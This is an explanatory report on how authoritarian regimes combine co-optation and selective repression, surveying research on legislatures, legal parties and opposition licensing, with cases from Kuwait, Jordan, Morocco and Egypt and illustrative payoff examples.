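# How authoritarian regimes co-opt some opponents and repress others

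## The ruler's problem and the tools for managing opponents

An authoritarian regime, or autocracy, is a system of government in which citizens have no regular and real opportunity to vote their leaders out. The ruler may be a monarch, a general, a party secretary or an elected president who has made defeat very unlikely. No such ruler governs alone, and few can fight everyone who wants them gone. Most therefore offer some opponents seats in parliament, ministries, contracts or a legal association, and jail, ban or impoverish others. Political scientists call the first practice co-optation and the second repression, and since the late 1990s they have increasingly studied when each keeps a ruler in office.

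Autocracies are slightly more common than democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies among 179 countries at the end of 2025, using scores that the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg produces each year from the judgements of several thousand experts. Of the 92 autocracies, 35 were closed autocracies, such as China and Saudi Arabia, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive. The other 57 were electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections on terms so unequal that the incumbent seldom loses. In Türkiye, for example, opposition parties compete for every office and win some local ones, but under conditions that favour the president. Electoral autocracies contain 46 percent of the world's population and closed ones 28 percent. Because some countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, the report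 gives a plausible range of 84 to 105 autocracies.

Any figure for how often autocrats lose elections depends partly on which governments are counted as autocracies, as Hungary shows. V-Dem listed Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, and in April 2026 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lost an election after sixteen years in power. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes 2026) instead counts Orbán among the leaders who eroded a democracy without completing the move to authoritarian rule. His defeat is therefore an autocrat's election loss under V-Dem's classification, but evidence that a damaged democracy still worked under the paper's.

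### Threats from inside and outside

Authoritarian rulers face threats from the elites who share in government and from the population. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, calls the first the problem of authoritarian power-sharing and the second the problem of authoritarian control. Elites can remove a ruler through a coup, or by splitting the ruling group so that part of it joins the opposition. Outsiders can do so through protest, armed rebellion or, where the regime holds elections, victory at the polls.

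For most of the twentieth century, insiders were the greater danger. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of the economic research, cites a count by Svolik of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, of whom coups deposed 205. Coups account for a smaller share of regime collapses. According to *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020), they ousted about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000. Much of the gap arises because a coup may replace the leader but leave the same group in power. Using data on 280 autocratic regimes, *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

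The threat from outsiders has since grown relative to the threat from insiders. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues count 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated 10 and elections 19, and many of those elections followed mass protest campaigns. Researchers who extended Svolik's data to 2012 reported in SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* that revolts accounted for 4 percent of individual autocrats' exits during the Cold War and 12 percent afterwards, while coups declined. This trend may not continue, since *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026), a study of mass mobilization from 1900 to 2019, found that its power to bring about democratic transitions differed greatly between periods.

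Protecting the ruler against one danger often increases the other. An army strong enough to put down a national uprising is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Able ministers and generals help a government head off discontent, but Egorov and Sonin point out that they are also more likely to betray the ruler. Many dictators therefore surround themselves with loyal mediocrities and end up knowing little about the country they govern. A freer press would supply some of the missing information, but it would also help protesters. Money spent on keeping loyalists content can't be spent on the police. Where politics runs along ethnic lines, shutting a rival group out of the cabinet makes it harder for that group to stage a coup but gives it more reason to start a civil war.

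### Buying an ally

Co-optation means giving an actual or potential opponent a benefit that lasts only while the opponent cooperates. For example, a president might make a troublesome union leader minister of labour, a post the president can take back at any time. Selective repression means coercing chosen people or groups rather than everyone who might oppose the ruler. For example, the police might arrest the six organisers of a strike and leave the other strikers alone.

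A hypothetical example shows why a ruler might prefer to combine co-optation with repression, or to use no force at all. Suppose a ruler collects 12 coins a year and commands forces with a strength of 3. The landowners, the miners and the clergy each have a strength of 2, and the stronger side wins any fight. It therefore takes at least two groups to unseat the ruler. Groups that win a revolt divide the 12 coins equally, but each loses 2 coins' worth of property in the fighting. The ruler can hire extra soldiers at 2 coins per unit of strength.

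| The ruler's choice | Cost | Ruler's side | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 3 | 4 (any two groups) | Ruler falls |
| Hire enough soldiers to beat two groups | 4 | 5 | 6 (all three) | Ruler falls |
| Hire enough soldiers to beat all three | 8 | 7 | 6 | Ruler survives and keeps 4 |
| Pay the landowners to join the ruler | 5 | 5 | 4 (miners and clergy) | Ruler survives and keeps 7 |

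The landowners' price is 5 coins because revolting with one other group would gain them 6 and lose them 2, so any offer above 4 beats rebellion. The ruler needs them as allies, because if they took the money and stayed at home, the miners and the clergy would still outnumber the ruler's forces by 4 to 3. The result depends on these figures. If soldiers cost 1 coin a unit, a force able to beat all three groups would cost 4, and fighting would be cheaper.

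The miners can respond by offering the landowners 7 of the 12 coins to change sides. The landowners would be unwise to accept, because once the ruler is gone, they and the miners are equally strong and nothing obliges the miners to settle for the smaller share. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep its promise once circumstances change. The ruler's offer has the same problem. If the ruler later destroyed both the miners and the clergy, the landowners would have no one left to revolt with, and the ruler would have no reason to keep paying them. A co-opted group may therefore have an interest in the survival of the ruler's other enemies.

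Real rulers face the same difficulty with their closest supporters. Boix and Svolik (2009) observe that most dictators lack the resources to govern alone and have to promise others a share of power. No independent authority can enforce that promise, because a body able to do so would itself limit the dictator. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that if a dictator cannot credibly promise not to abuse those who stay loyal, they have little reason to remain so, and the danger of overthrow is permanent. In her account, ruling parties and elections partly solve this problem, and legislatures may do something similar for opponents.

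Opponents face a coordination problem. They would win by acting together, but each group holds back or acts alone because it cannot rely on the others. If the miners rise on Monday and the clergy wait, the miners lose by 2 to 3, and the clergy lose by the same margin when their turn comes. A ruler who can keep groups in doubt about one another may not have to pay any of them. Egorov and Sonin explain sham elections partly in this way. The ruler reports a vote share higher than any seen in democracies to project strength and so discourage people from joining a protest.

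Examples like this isolate one mechanism and leave out nearly everything else. An important omission here is that when the landowners receive 5 coins for having been dangerous, the miners and the clergy learn that being dangerous is rewarded. Egorov and Sonin, whose survey contains many formal models, caution that a game between a dictator and one subordinate does not describe an actual dictatorship, just as a game between an owner and a manager does not describe a firm.

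### Three pillars of stability

People put up with a government for reasons besides payment and force. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) proposed that every lasting autocracy rests on legitimation, repression and co-optation, and matched each to a source of danger.

Legitimation is the process of gaining support among ordinary citizens, who might otherwise revolt. People give specific support in return for results such as growth, order and social security, and diffuse support because of what the regime stands for, which may be an ideology, a religion, the nation or a charismatic leader. Repression keeps the demands of organised opponents from threatening the regime. Gerschewski distinguishes high-intensity repression, such as shooting at a mass demonstration or imprisoning a well-known party leader, from low-intensity forms such as surveillance, harassment and the denial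 of jobs or university places. Co-optation ties strategically important people to the ruling group and guards against splits within it.

He defines co-optation more narrowly than this report does. He has mainly military and business elites in mind and counts benefits for the wider population as a source of specific support. Under the broader definition above, a village that receives a road for as long as it votes for the ruling party has been co-opted, and so has a general with a seat on a company's board. The discussion below focuses on repression and co-optation and includes legitimation only where it alters the effect of one or the other.

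The tools interact. Co-opting ambitious members of the elite deprives the opposition of possible leaders, while repression makes it harder for those who remain to mobilise followers. Burma's military government used both on its own officers in the two decades after the long-time ruler Ne Win withdrew in 1988. According to Gerschewski, the junta gave officers separate domains, each with enough benefits to keep them loyal but too little power to make any of them a rival. It also collected incriminating evidence against them in case it needed to discipline them.

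Repression and legitimation are hard to combine, because violence can destroy the support that a regime relies on to avoid using it. A regime with a strong ideology may be able to justify harsh measures to its followers, but one that depends on economic performance for support has less scope to use them. Gerschewski therefore expected stable autocracies to cluster in two types. The first combines ideology, heavy repression and co-optation through formal bodies such as a party. The second combines good economic performance, milder repression and informal patronage, and encourages its citizens to stay out of politics. He left this hypothesis for later research to test.

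### Why survival is weak evidence

Dictatorships with political parties and legislatures last longer than those without them, and Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, found that they also have less instability when leaders change. But rulers choose their tactics, including whether to create these institutions, in response to the threats they face. Those threats also affect survival directly, so we can't conclude from this pattern alone that parties and legislatures keep dictatorships alive.

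A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 50 rulers face a strong opposition and 50 face a weak one. Without a legislature, 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second would lose power within ten years. Suppose also that opening a legislature lowers each ruler's risk by 10 percentage points.

If mainly threatened rulers open a legislature, say 40 of the 50 with strong opponents and 10 of the 50 with weak ones, then 21 of the 50 rulers with legislatures fall (42 percent), compared with 14 of the 50 without (28 percent), so a useful institution appears harmful. If mainly secure rulers take the risk of opening one, with the numbers reversed, 18 percent of rulers with legislatures fall and 52 percent of those without, so a 10-point benefit appears to be 34 points. A researcher cannot tell from a simple comparison of survival rates which of these situations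 produced the data.

Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski, who did much to revive the study of dictators' parliaments, tried to deal with this by estimating how much institutional accommodation each ruler needed. As Gerschewski describes their method, they predicted whether a regime would have no party, one party or several in its legislature, using predictors that included the ruler's military or civilian background, the number of past changes of leader, the parties the ruler had inherited and the country's mineral wealth. They then compared how rulers fared when they allowed fewer or more parties than predicted. This is a clear improvement on comparing dictatorships with and without legislatures. But it works only to the extent that the predictors capture the threat as the ruler saw it at the time, and they can't include everything rulers know about their generals.

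The effect of repression is even harder to judge. Studies have variously found that it reduces dissent, increases it or makes no difference, a pattern the political scientist Christian Davenport called the "punishment puzzle". Governments tend to repress when they expect trouble, so arrests and protests may rise together even when the arrests deter some protests. Where fear is most effective, researchers may have almost nothing to count, because nobody protests and the police don't need to act. Egorov and Sonin similarly argue that the threat of an uprising can constrain a ruler even if no uprising takes place.

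Some tactics are also easier to measure than others. Researchers have several cross-national scores for repression, and they can count parties and cabinet changes from public records. Gerschewski knew of no suitable indicator of informal patronage for large comparisons, so scholars had to rely on the judgement of country experts. The most persuasive studies of these tactics tend to use cases where something other than the ruler's assessment of the threat, such as a fixed legal threshold, a very close vote or an unexpected death, determined who received a benefit or a punishment.

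## Legislatures and legal parties as a means of co-optation

Most dictatorships have a parliament. *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* (Gandhi 2008) reports that the share with a legislature ranged from 60 to 88 percent in the decades after the Second World War. Opposition parties with seats are less common. Regimes allowed several parties to exist in 58 percent of country-years (each country counted once for every year of dictatorship), but parties other than the regime's own could enter the legislature in only half of those. Some rulers repeatedly close and reopen parliament, as King Hussein of Jordan did four times.

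Gandhi argues that a legislature helps a dictator make concessions to possible opponents, and that some dictators need to make more concessions than others. Many observers have instead dismissed legislatures and legal parties as a show for foreign governments and donors. Gandhi objects that if they were only for show and had no drawbacks, every dictator would have them. Others see them as early steps towards democracy, but that makes it hard to explain why any dictator would tolerate them.

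### What a seat gives an opponent

A ruler might offer the leader of a farmers' movement a seat in a parliament that has never defeated a government bill. The seat brings a salary and useful business contacts. It may also bring immunity, meaning that prosecutors need the chamber's consent to charge a member. Immunity can protect members even under military rule. In 1967–68 Brazil's congress refused to let the generals prosecute a member who had insulted the armed forces in a speech. The farmers' leader may also win small policy changes, such as cheaper fertiliser. All of this ends if the leader calls the farmers out to protest, and probably also if someone else overthrows the regime and dissolves its parliament.

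A seat in the legislature can make revolt less attractive to an opposition leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying quiet is worth 1 to the leader without a seat and 5 with one, while a successful revolt is worth 15 and a failed one nothing. The leader then gains by revolting if the chance of success is above 1 in 15 without a seat, or above 1 in 3 with one. If the regime weakens until a revolt has a 40 percent chance of success, revolting is worth 6 and staying quiet with a seat is still worth 5, so the ruler must improve the offer or lose the leader's cooperation.

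Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, argue that a ruler who faces a weak opposition may need only a single party, which offers careers to people willing to collaborate. Opponents who see a real chance of overthrowing the ruler will want more, and the ruler may have to let independent parties into the legislature.

A ruler can give opponents money privately, without a parliament. Policy concessions are harder to arrange, because each side has to learn what the other will accept and the agreement then has to become law. Gandhi and Przeworski argue that a legislature suits this purpose because the ruler decides who gets in, members can make demands without appearing to resist the regime, and much of the bargaining happens out of public view. King Hussein gave the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, influence over education and social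 policy in return for its cooperation. Edward Gierek, a former leader of communist Poland, said in 1990 that he had meant to give Catholics a quarter of the seats in parliament to broaden the regime's base.

The arrangement has risks for the ruler. The Brazilian congress that protected its member also rejected a tax bill and a trade bill, although the generals had designed both of its parties, one to support them and the other to act as an official opposition. Such defeats are rare, and Gandhi and Przeworski cite a finding that autocrats get more than 96 percent of their bills through the legislature. They acknowledge that the figure excludes changes made before a bill reaches the floor, so a parliament that approves everything may be powerless or may have received its concessions in advance.

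### Longer rule, and the trouble with measuring it

To test their argument, Gandhi and Przeworski assembled data on 139 countries from 1946 to 1996, with one observation for each year of authoritarian rule, 3,518 in all. They scored each observation by how far the regime had opened its legislature:

| Score | Situation |
|---|---|
| 0 | No parties, or several parties but no legislature |
| 1 | One party, with or without a legislature |
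| 2 | More than one independent party in the legislature |

The scores followed the pattern Gandhi and Przeworski expected. Rulers who could live off mineral exports, and so needed less cooperation from others, allowed fewer parties. Civilian dictators allowed the most parties, military dictators fewer, and monarchs the fewest. Gandhi and Przeworski argue that a general can govern through the army and a king through the royal household, while a civilian has to build an organisation. Civilians had a legislature in 92.5 percent of their years in power, compared with about 60 percent for the other two groups. Rulers also conceded more when they had inherited parties, when their regime had already gone through several leaders, and when more of the world was democratic.

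Gandhi and Przeworski concluded that legislatures with parties lengthen a ruler's time in office if the ruler concedes enough to match the threat. Gandhi's book extends the data to 2002 and supports the same conclusion. But the data are a weak measure of co-optation, because they record only that a party has seats, and we have to assume that the seats changed its behaviour.

The scores can be misleading. Kuwait has no formal political parties, so under these rules it would score 0, below a one-party state with no legislature at all. Yet many scholars regard its National Assembly as the strongest legislature among the Gulf monarchies. *Contested or established* (2019) points to a related difficulty. A dictatorship can have a parliament whether its institutions constrain the leader or the leader has almost complete control.

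Critics including Thomas Pepinsky (2014), Anne Meng (2020) and Meng, Jack Paine and Robert Powell (2023) have also suggested that institutions may result from a ruler's strength, because secure rulers are the ones who can safely allow them. Gandhi and Przeworski use predictors that mainly reflect the ruler's need for help and the opposition's strength, and are less informative about the ruler's own strength. Some of the benefit they attribute to legislatures may therefore come from the security of the rulers who had them.

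### Allies who watch the ruler

A legislature may also help a ruler for reasons that have little to do with the opposition. Boix and Svolik argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that it lets the ruler's existing allies check whether the ruler is keeping promises to them. Suppose a president has promised regional bosses a share of the government's income, but only the president knows how large that income is. If the president announces one year that there is nothing to share, the bosses can't tell whether this is true, and they can punish the president only by rebelling. Rebelling every time the money stops would bring down an honest president in a bad year, but never rebelling would let the president claim that every year is bad.

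A body that meets regularly and sees the accounts solves much of this problem, because the bosses can limit rebellion to cases of actual cheating. A politburo, the small committee at the top of a communist party, can do this as well as a parliament can.

The accounts are of little use, however, unless the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. In Boix and Svolik's model, an ally who stays loyal receives *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. An ally who joins a challenger receives θ, less a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds if more than a share ρ* of the allies join it. Each ally has a slightly different impression of what the challenger is offering and can't be sure what the others will do. An ally who is exactly undecided has no reason to think one level of participation more likely than another, and so puts the chance of failure at ρ*. Staying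 loyal is then worth ρ*b, and rebelling is worth θ − ρ*r. The two are equal when

θ = ρ*(b + r).

Allies desert when the challenger offers more than this. If *b* and *r* are both 1 and half the allies must join, a challenger has to offer more than 1 to unseat a ruler who pays, but only more than 0.5 to unseat one who cheats. Cheating becomes much less dangerous if the ruler grows stronger, so that nine-tenths of the allies must join. A cheating ruler is then safe against any offer up to 0.9, almost as safe as a paying ruler was before. Boix and Svolik predict that rulers in this position will stop sharing power and abandon the institutions that supported it.

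Their statistical results fit the theory. Whether a country had a legislature varied, as they expected, with how concentrated its exports were and with the end of the Cold War, which they use as signs of a shift in power between rulers and allies. Leaders with institutions also stayed in power longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns.

Most of these findings fit Gandhi and Przeworski's account too. A ruler with one rich export needs less cooperation from the public and depends less on allies. The end of the Cold War left many dictators with fewer foreign patrons, but it also increased the number of democracies and so the pressure to make concessions to the opposition. Both theories predict longer rule. The result on downturns favours Boix and Svolik somewhat more, since allies would most suspect the ruler of hiding money during a slump. But an opposition with seats to lose might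 also stay calmer then.

A legislature could co-opt outsiders, let allies monitor the ruler, or do both. A better test of these explanations would look at who sits in the institution and which threats to the ruler decline. If legislatures work through co-optation, giving seats to independent parties should reduce protests and revolts, and a council of insiders should reduce them much less. If they work through monitoring, any body that gives allies access to the regime's accounts should reduce coups, even if it has no opposition members, and the benefit should disappear once the ruler is too strong to fear the allies.

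### Coups, new dictatorships and democratisation

Evidence on coups suggests that legislatures matter to regime insiders. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied 114 autocracies and 134 coups between 1950 and 2004. They estimated that the risk of a coup was almost seven times higher without an elected legislature than with one. Purges, measured by counting newspaper reports of political opponents being jailed or executed, were associated with a higher risk. They suggest that members of the elite who fear being purged next have a reason to attempt a coup first.

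Information about legislatures also helped considerably in predicting coups. Bove and Rivera's full model scored 0.849 on a common measure of predictive performance, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The score fell to 0.777 when legislatures were left out, but only to 0.832 when protests and strikes, a familiar warning sign, were left out.

The sevenfold difference probably overstates what a ruler would gain by opening a parliament. Officers who seize power often close the legislature and are then exposed to a coup by other officers. Bove and Rivera controlled for military rule and earlier coups, and found no sign that coups themselves led to fewer legislatures. They also got similar results when they used the presence of a legislature one, two or three years earlier. But the controls they describe don't include how long the ruler has been in office, and a new ruler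 may lack both a parliament and a settled group of supporters. Another weakness is that their measure of purges includes the punishment of opponents outside the regime. A legislature also didn't guarantee safety, since 18 percent of the coups, including Thailand's in 1957, happened in countries with an elected legislature and no recorded purge.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that allies were monitoring the ruler. Bove and Rivera think a legislature also gives the elite a place to negotiate economic policy and reformers a peaceful way to press for change. They add that it helps the ruler identify discontented insiders and punish them selectively. In that case the ruler is monitoring the allies, which is nearly the opposite of what Boix and Svolik describe.

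Rulers may also care about what replaces them. *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (Wright and Escribà-Folch, 2011) uses data on 108 countries from 1946 to 2002 to distinguish regime collapses that led to another dictatorship from those that led to democracy. Legislatures were associated with a lower risk of a new dictatorship, as we would expect if they prevent coups and other takeovers from within. Parties were associated with a higher chance of democracy. In one analysis that excluded regimes built around a single leader, the yearly likelihood of democratisation was 0.6 percent with no parties, 0.8 percent with one and 3.1 percent with several.

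Wright and Escribà-Folch argue that a party can protect the old elite after a transition. Mexico's long-ruling party, the PRI, lost the presidency in 2000 but won the largest share of the vote for the lower house three years later. People who expect to keep some influence under democracy have less reason to fight it. Legal parties might therefore help a ruler's supporters while making the regime less durable. This effect is hard to see in studies that measure only how long each leader stays in office.

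Wright and Escribà-Folch allowed for the possibility that the prospect of a transition affects a ruler's choice of institutions, but some of their results depend on the details of the model. When they removed the control for military rule, legislatures also appeared to lower the chance of democratisation. They counted parties outside the ruling front whether or not they had seats, so their "several parties" category is looser than Gandhi and Przeworski's.

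### Testing the bargain directly

Researchers have recently tried to go beyond recording whether a parliament exists. Hecht (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival*, observes that empirical support is still limited for the common belief that legislatures stabilise autocracies by helping leaders commit to sharing power. Hecht's *Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset* scores how much influence each legislature has over policy and state resources, so researchers can examine whether stronger legislatures help a regime more than weak ones do. It covers 6,814 country-years from 1946 to 2023 and gives a margin of uncertainty for every score.

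Another approach is to look at what individual members do after receiving a benefit. Tavana and York (2025), in *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, collected more than 150,000 votes on laws that Kuwait's National Assembly passed between 1963 and 2016. Kuwait is unusually convenient for this purpose because ministers' votes show what the regime wanted. The emir appoints the ministers and can dismiss them at any time, and they vote in the assembly alongside its fifty elected members. Since the assembly's first year, ministers had never split between yes and no on a final vote.

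Elected members of Kuwait's parliament opposed the ministers in roughly one vote in ten. Tavana and York asked whether this changed when the regime had more money. They looked at oil revenue because Kuwait has little control over the world oil price. Within the same parliamentary term, a typical rise in oil revenue (one standard deviation) went with a 2.3-percentage-point increase in the share of votes cast with the ministers, which would remove about a quarter of the dissent.

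Members of Islamist, liberal and other ideological groups responded less than half as strongly to oil revenue as other members did, but they did respond to influence over policy. They voted with the regime 1.6 percentage points more often when one of their group joined the cabinet, and 5.3 points more often on bills in a particular field when an ally ran the relevant ministry. The minister's presence at the vote made no such difference, which suggests that members were responding to the bill's content rather than to pressure in the chamber. In 1996, for example, Islamist members worked with the cabinet to pass a law ending mixed-sex teaching at Kuwait University, a measure the government had repeatedly opposed.

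This is good evidence that both money and policy can win votes, although Tavana and York couldn't trace payments to members. They point to a scandal in 2011, when a newspaper reported that 17 million dinars, about $61 million, had gone into one legislator's bank account. High oil prices also make the whole country richer, so members may simply be more content. Tavana and York controlled for inflation to reduce this problem, but inflation captures only part of how well off people feel.

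Members were not completely compliant either. In *Cooptation in Practice*, an earlier draft of the study, Tavana and York (2020) found that only 14 percent of members sided with the ministers on every final vote. According to the published version, 26 laws passed despite the ministers' opposition, and the emir usually let the assembly continue afterwards. In some legislative terms, though, cooperation fell shortly before the emir dissolved the assembly.

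Rulers fear street protest more than votes in parliament. Reuter and Robertson (2015) compared records of opposition protest with co-optation in 83 regional legislatures in Russia, measuring co-optation by who held leadership posts, such as committee chairs. The Communists, the country's largest legal opposition party, held fewer protests where they had such posts. In Reuter and Robertson's interpretation, party leaders received access to money and influence and in return kept their supporters at home.

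This evidence fits the idea of co-optation better than a count of parties does, because a leadership post is a specific benefit and the absence of protest is what the ruler wants in return. It also supports the view that rulers can use legislatures to manage outsiders as well as allies. The causation could still run the other way, since regional authorities may prefer to give posts to Communists who were already unlikely to protest.

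Whether co-optation succeeds also depends on how heavily an opposition leader relies on party activists, Buckles (2017) argues in *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*. Activists organise collective action, which makes a party worth co-opting, but they tend to oppose any deal with the regime. A leader with few activists can accept a seat more freely but has less to offer the ruler.

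## Licensing some opponents and excluding others

Russia's Communists could limit street protests in return for committee posts only because the law let them organise. Many regimes give that permission to some opponents and refuse it to others. Lust-Okar (2005) argues in *Structures of Contestation* that a ruler's choice of which opponents to permit affects whether opponents work together and whether they challenge the ruler when the economy does badly.

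She calls the rules on who may take part in politics a structure of contestation. The structure is unified if the ruler treats all opponents alike, either by letting every group compete within set limits or by banning them all. It is divided if some groups may compete while others remain illegal. Enforcement matters as well as law, since a banned group may operate openly for years.

The theory addresses why opposition parties respond differently to long economic crises. In some Arab countries, they became bolder. In others, parties that had challenged the government early in a crisis fell quiet later, when the public was angrier. Their silence is puzzling because more people are willing to protest as prices rise and jobs disappear, which we might expect to embolden the opposition.

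### How a crisis can silence a legal party

In a divided system, a legal party can protest at less risk than a banned group, because the police tolerate it as long as it respects certain limits. Early in a crisis, the party can use a march or a strike to let people express their anger and to gain bargaining power, while the banned radicals still have too little support to exploit the occasion.

As the crisis continues, the radicals gain followers. Starting their own protest is still dangerous, but joining one organized by a legal party is much safer. The party then risks its privileges for a protest it no longer controls and for demands it may not share, so it stops organizing protests. This leaves the radicals with none to join, and there may be little protest even though discontent has grown.

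In this example with invented numbers, the same crisis can lead to protest under one structure and silence under the other. A moderate party wants a fairer election law, which it values at 10. It loses 2 to arrests and injuries whenever it protests. Early in the crisis it would march alone, with a 30 percent chance of success. Later the radicals would join, which raises the chance to 50 percent but lowers the value of success to 8, because they would press their own demands. In the divided system the party also has a licence worth 5, which it loses if it marches with a banned group.

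| Stage and structure | Expected benefit | Cost | Gain from protesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, either structure | 30% of 10 = 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Late, unified | 50% of 8 = 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Late, divided | 50% of 8 = 4 | 2 + 5 = 7 | −3 |

Under a unified structure, the party has more reason to protest as the crisis goes on. If every group is legal, the party can march with the radicals without breaking any rule, and if every group is banned, it has no licence to lose. Under a divided structure, the party protests early in the crisis and then stops.

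The licence doesn't have to be generous. In this example, anything worth more than 2 would keep the party from protesting. But it works only because the radicals would join the protest. If the party could march without them late in the crisis, with a 40 percent chance of winning 10, it would expect to gain 2 and would protest. By contrast, rewarding a politician with a seat in parliament can encourage restraint even if there are no radicals.

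### Morocco, Jordan and Egypt

Lust-Okar tested the argument on three countries, including Morocco, which had a divided structure under King Hassan II. The king revived party politics and elections in the mid-1970s but kept Islamists out. In January 1984 price rises set off riots. According to MERIP (1984), a magazine on Middle Eastern politics, the king went on television to cancel further increases while the security forces suppressed the demonstrations. Order returned within days, although the economic conditions behind the riots had not changed. Lust-Okar argues that the legal opposition became less willing to challenge the king as the crisis continued.

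The general strike of December 1990 fits this account awkwardly. Union federations with ties to legal opposition parties called it after years of austerity. Unemployment among people under 21 was above 30 percent, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Moroccans general strike for higher wages, 1990*. The strikers wanted better pay and did not ask for limits on the king's power, so the theory may still hold if it concerns only demands for political change. Still, a general strike so late in the crisis suggests that the legal opposition's restraint was only partial.

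Jordan is the main contrast. King Hussein banned political parties in 1957, held parliamentary elections again in 1989 after riots over price rises, and legalised parties in 1992. Lust-Okar treats Jordan's structure as unified, and opponents there became more willing to press for reform as economic trouble continued. Secular parties and the Muslim Brotherhood allied to demand further democratisation, although they wanted very different things.

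The classification is open to dispute, however, because the arrangement looks at least partly divided during the decades when parties were illegal. The king let the Brotherhood operate openly as a charitable society and gave it cabinet posts, partly as a counterweight to the left, while leftists had no such privileges.

Egypt allows a comparison within one country. Lust-Okar classifies the structure under Gamal Abdel Nasser and Anwar Sadat as unified, and finds that their opponents became more willing to challenge them as crises went on. Sadat treated his opponents alike in September 1981, when he jailed Islamists, leftists and liberals in a single wave of arrests. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, licensed several secular parties and kept the Brotherhood formally illegal. These parties were reluctant to exploit a long crisis. When militant Islamists turned to violence, secular politicians argued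 over whether to legalise the Brotherhood in the hope of moderating it, and some tacitly supported the government's repression.

Comparing presidents within Egypt avoids many differences between countries, but Egypt's economy, foreign alliances and opposition movements also changed between the 1960s and the 1990s. With so few cases, it is hard to be sure that the legal line between licensed and excluded opponents caused the difference.

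Cavatorta's *Divided they stand, divided they fail* offers a simpler explanation for Morocco, attributing the weakness of opposition alliances there to ideological and strategic differences between Islamists and secular liberals. If that is right, the two camps would have struggled to cooperate whatever the king's rules were. Similar differences did not prevent cooperation in Jordan, which counts against this as a general explanation. But Moroccan secularists and Islamists may have disagreed more than their counterparts in Jordan, and the king's rules may have widened the gap by keeping the two sides apart.

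### Why a ruler may need feared radicals

A ruler who relies on a divided structure has a reason not to destroy the excluded radicals. If they became too weak to take over a protest, the moderates in the legal party could march without fear of them. The ruler does best when the radicals are strong enough to frighten the moderates but too weak to threaten the regime by themselves.

The balance between co-opting and repressing opponents is hard to keep. Sadat released Islamists from prison in the 1970s and courted the Brotherhood. The Islamists gained strength without becoming loyal, and militants assassinated him in 1981, a month after he ordered mass arrests. His case shows the danger of the tactic, but it doesn't show that rulers generally keep radicals strong on purpose. A government may fail to eliminate a banned movement because it lacks the means.

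In a related argument in 2011, Lust-Okar, by then publishing as Ellen Lust, wrote that secular opponents in the Middle East and North Africa feared that Islamists who won power in an election would never hold another. They had watched Iran's revolutionaries overthrow the Shah in 1979 and then repress the secular groups that had helped them. Islamists who promised to respect democracy therefore faced a commitment problem. Rulers encouraged this fear by presenting themselves as the only alternative to an Islamist state.

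Banning Islamists increased the fear of them. A banned movement has no membership rolls or open rallies from which others can judge its size, so a small group that uses violence can look like a mass movement. Repression also strengthened militants at the expense of moderates. Secular politicians had little contact with Islamist leaders, so they could not tell whether a fiery speech was a statement of intent or a way to keep supporters happy.

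Algeria seemed to confirm the danger. When the Islamic Salvation Front was on course to win the parliamentary election of 1991–92, the army cancelled the vote with support from part of the secular opposition, and a civil war followed. A Moroccan intellectual told Lust-Okar in 1995, "We look to Algeria and Iran and know that we are much better ..."

The party here fears what will happen if the protest succeeds, whereas in the payoff example it fears what the government will do to it if a protest gets out of hand. Fear of a successful protest can restrain even an unlicensed party.

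Lust-Okar looked for the pattern in 42 Muslim-majority countries. She tested whether those that allowed independent Islamist groups to take part in politics in 1980 had liberalised more than the others by 1990 and by 2000. In the Middle East and North Africa, allowing Islamists was associated with more reform by 1990, as her argument implies, but elsewhere it was associated with less. She attributes the difference to the failed alliances in Iran, Syria and Egypt, which mattered more to people in the same region.

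These results are tentative. Missing data removed up to 16 countries from some models, and few regimes in the region allowed Islamists in 1980, so a handful of places such as Jordan and Kuwait may account for much of the regional finding. By 2000 the association was no longer statistically significant in the full model. Lust-Okar expected it to fade as regimes changed their rules, but a weak association could also have lost significance without those changes.

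### When the line moves

Lust-Okar's argument about crises is easiest to test if regimes don't change which groups are legal while the economy worsens. Evidence on opposition media suggests that they often do. *First, the Bad News* (McGreevy-Stafford 2020) covers which opposition groups could publish newspapers, run websites or broadcast in ten Arab countries between 1992 and 2017. Regimes were far more likely to tolerate opposition media in years of low unemployment, high growth and plentiful oil and gas revenue. They became much less tolerant after the uprisings of 2011.

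Bahrain shows how quickly a group's position can change. King Hamad let Al-Wefaq, an Islamist group that called for a genuine constitutional monarchy, run a website and a weekly newspaper through the 2000s. In September 2010 the government banned the paper and blocked the site. It restored access in 2012 and blocked the site again in 2016.

This is only an indirect test, because it concerns permission to publish rather than permission to compete in elections, and the data don't record whether each group protested. But it raises a problem for the crisis argument. If rulers withdraw tolerance when the economy declines, opponents may fall silent mainly because of new repression rather than the existing division between legal and illegal groups.

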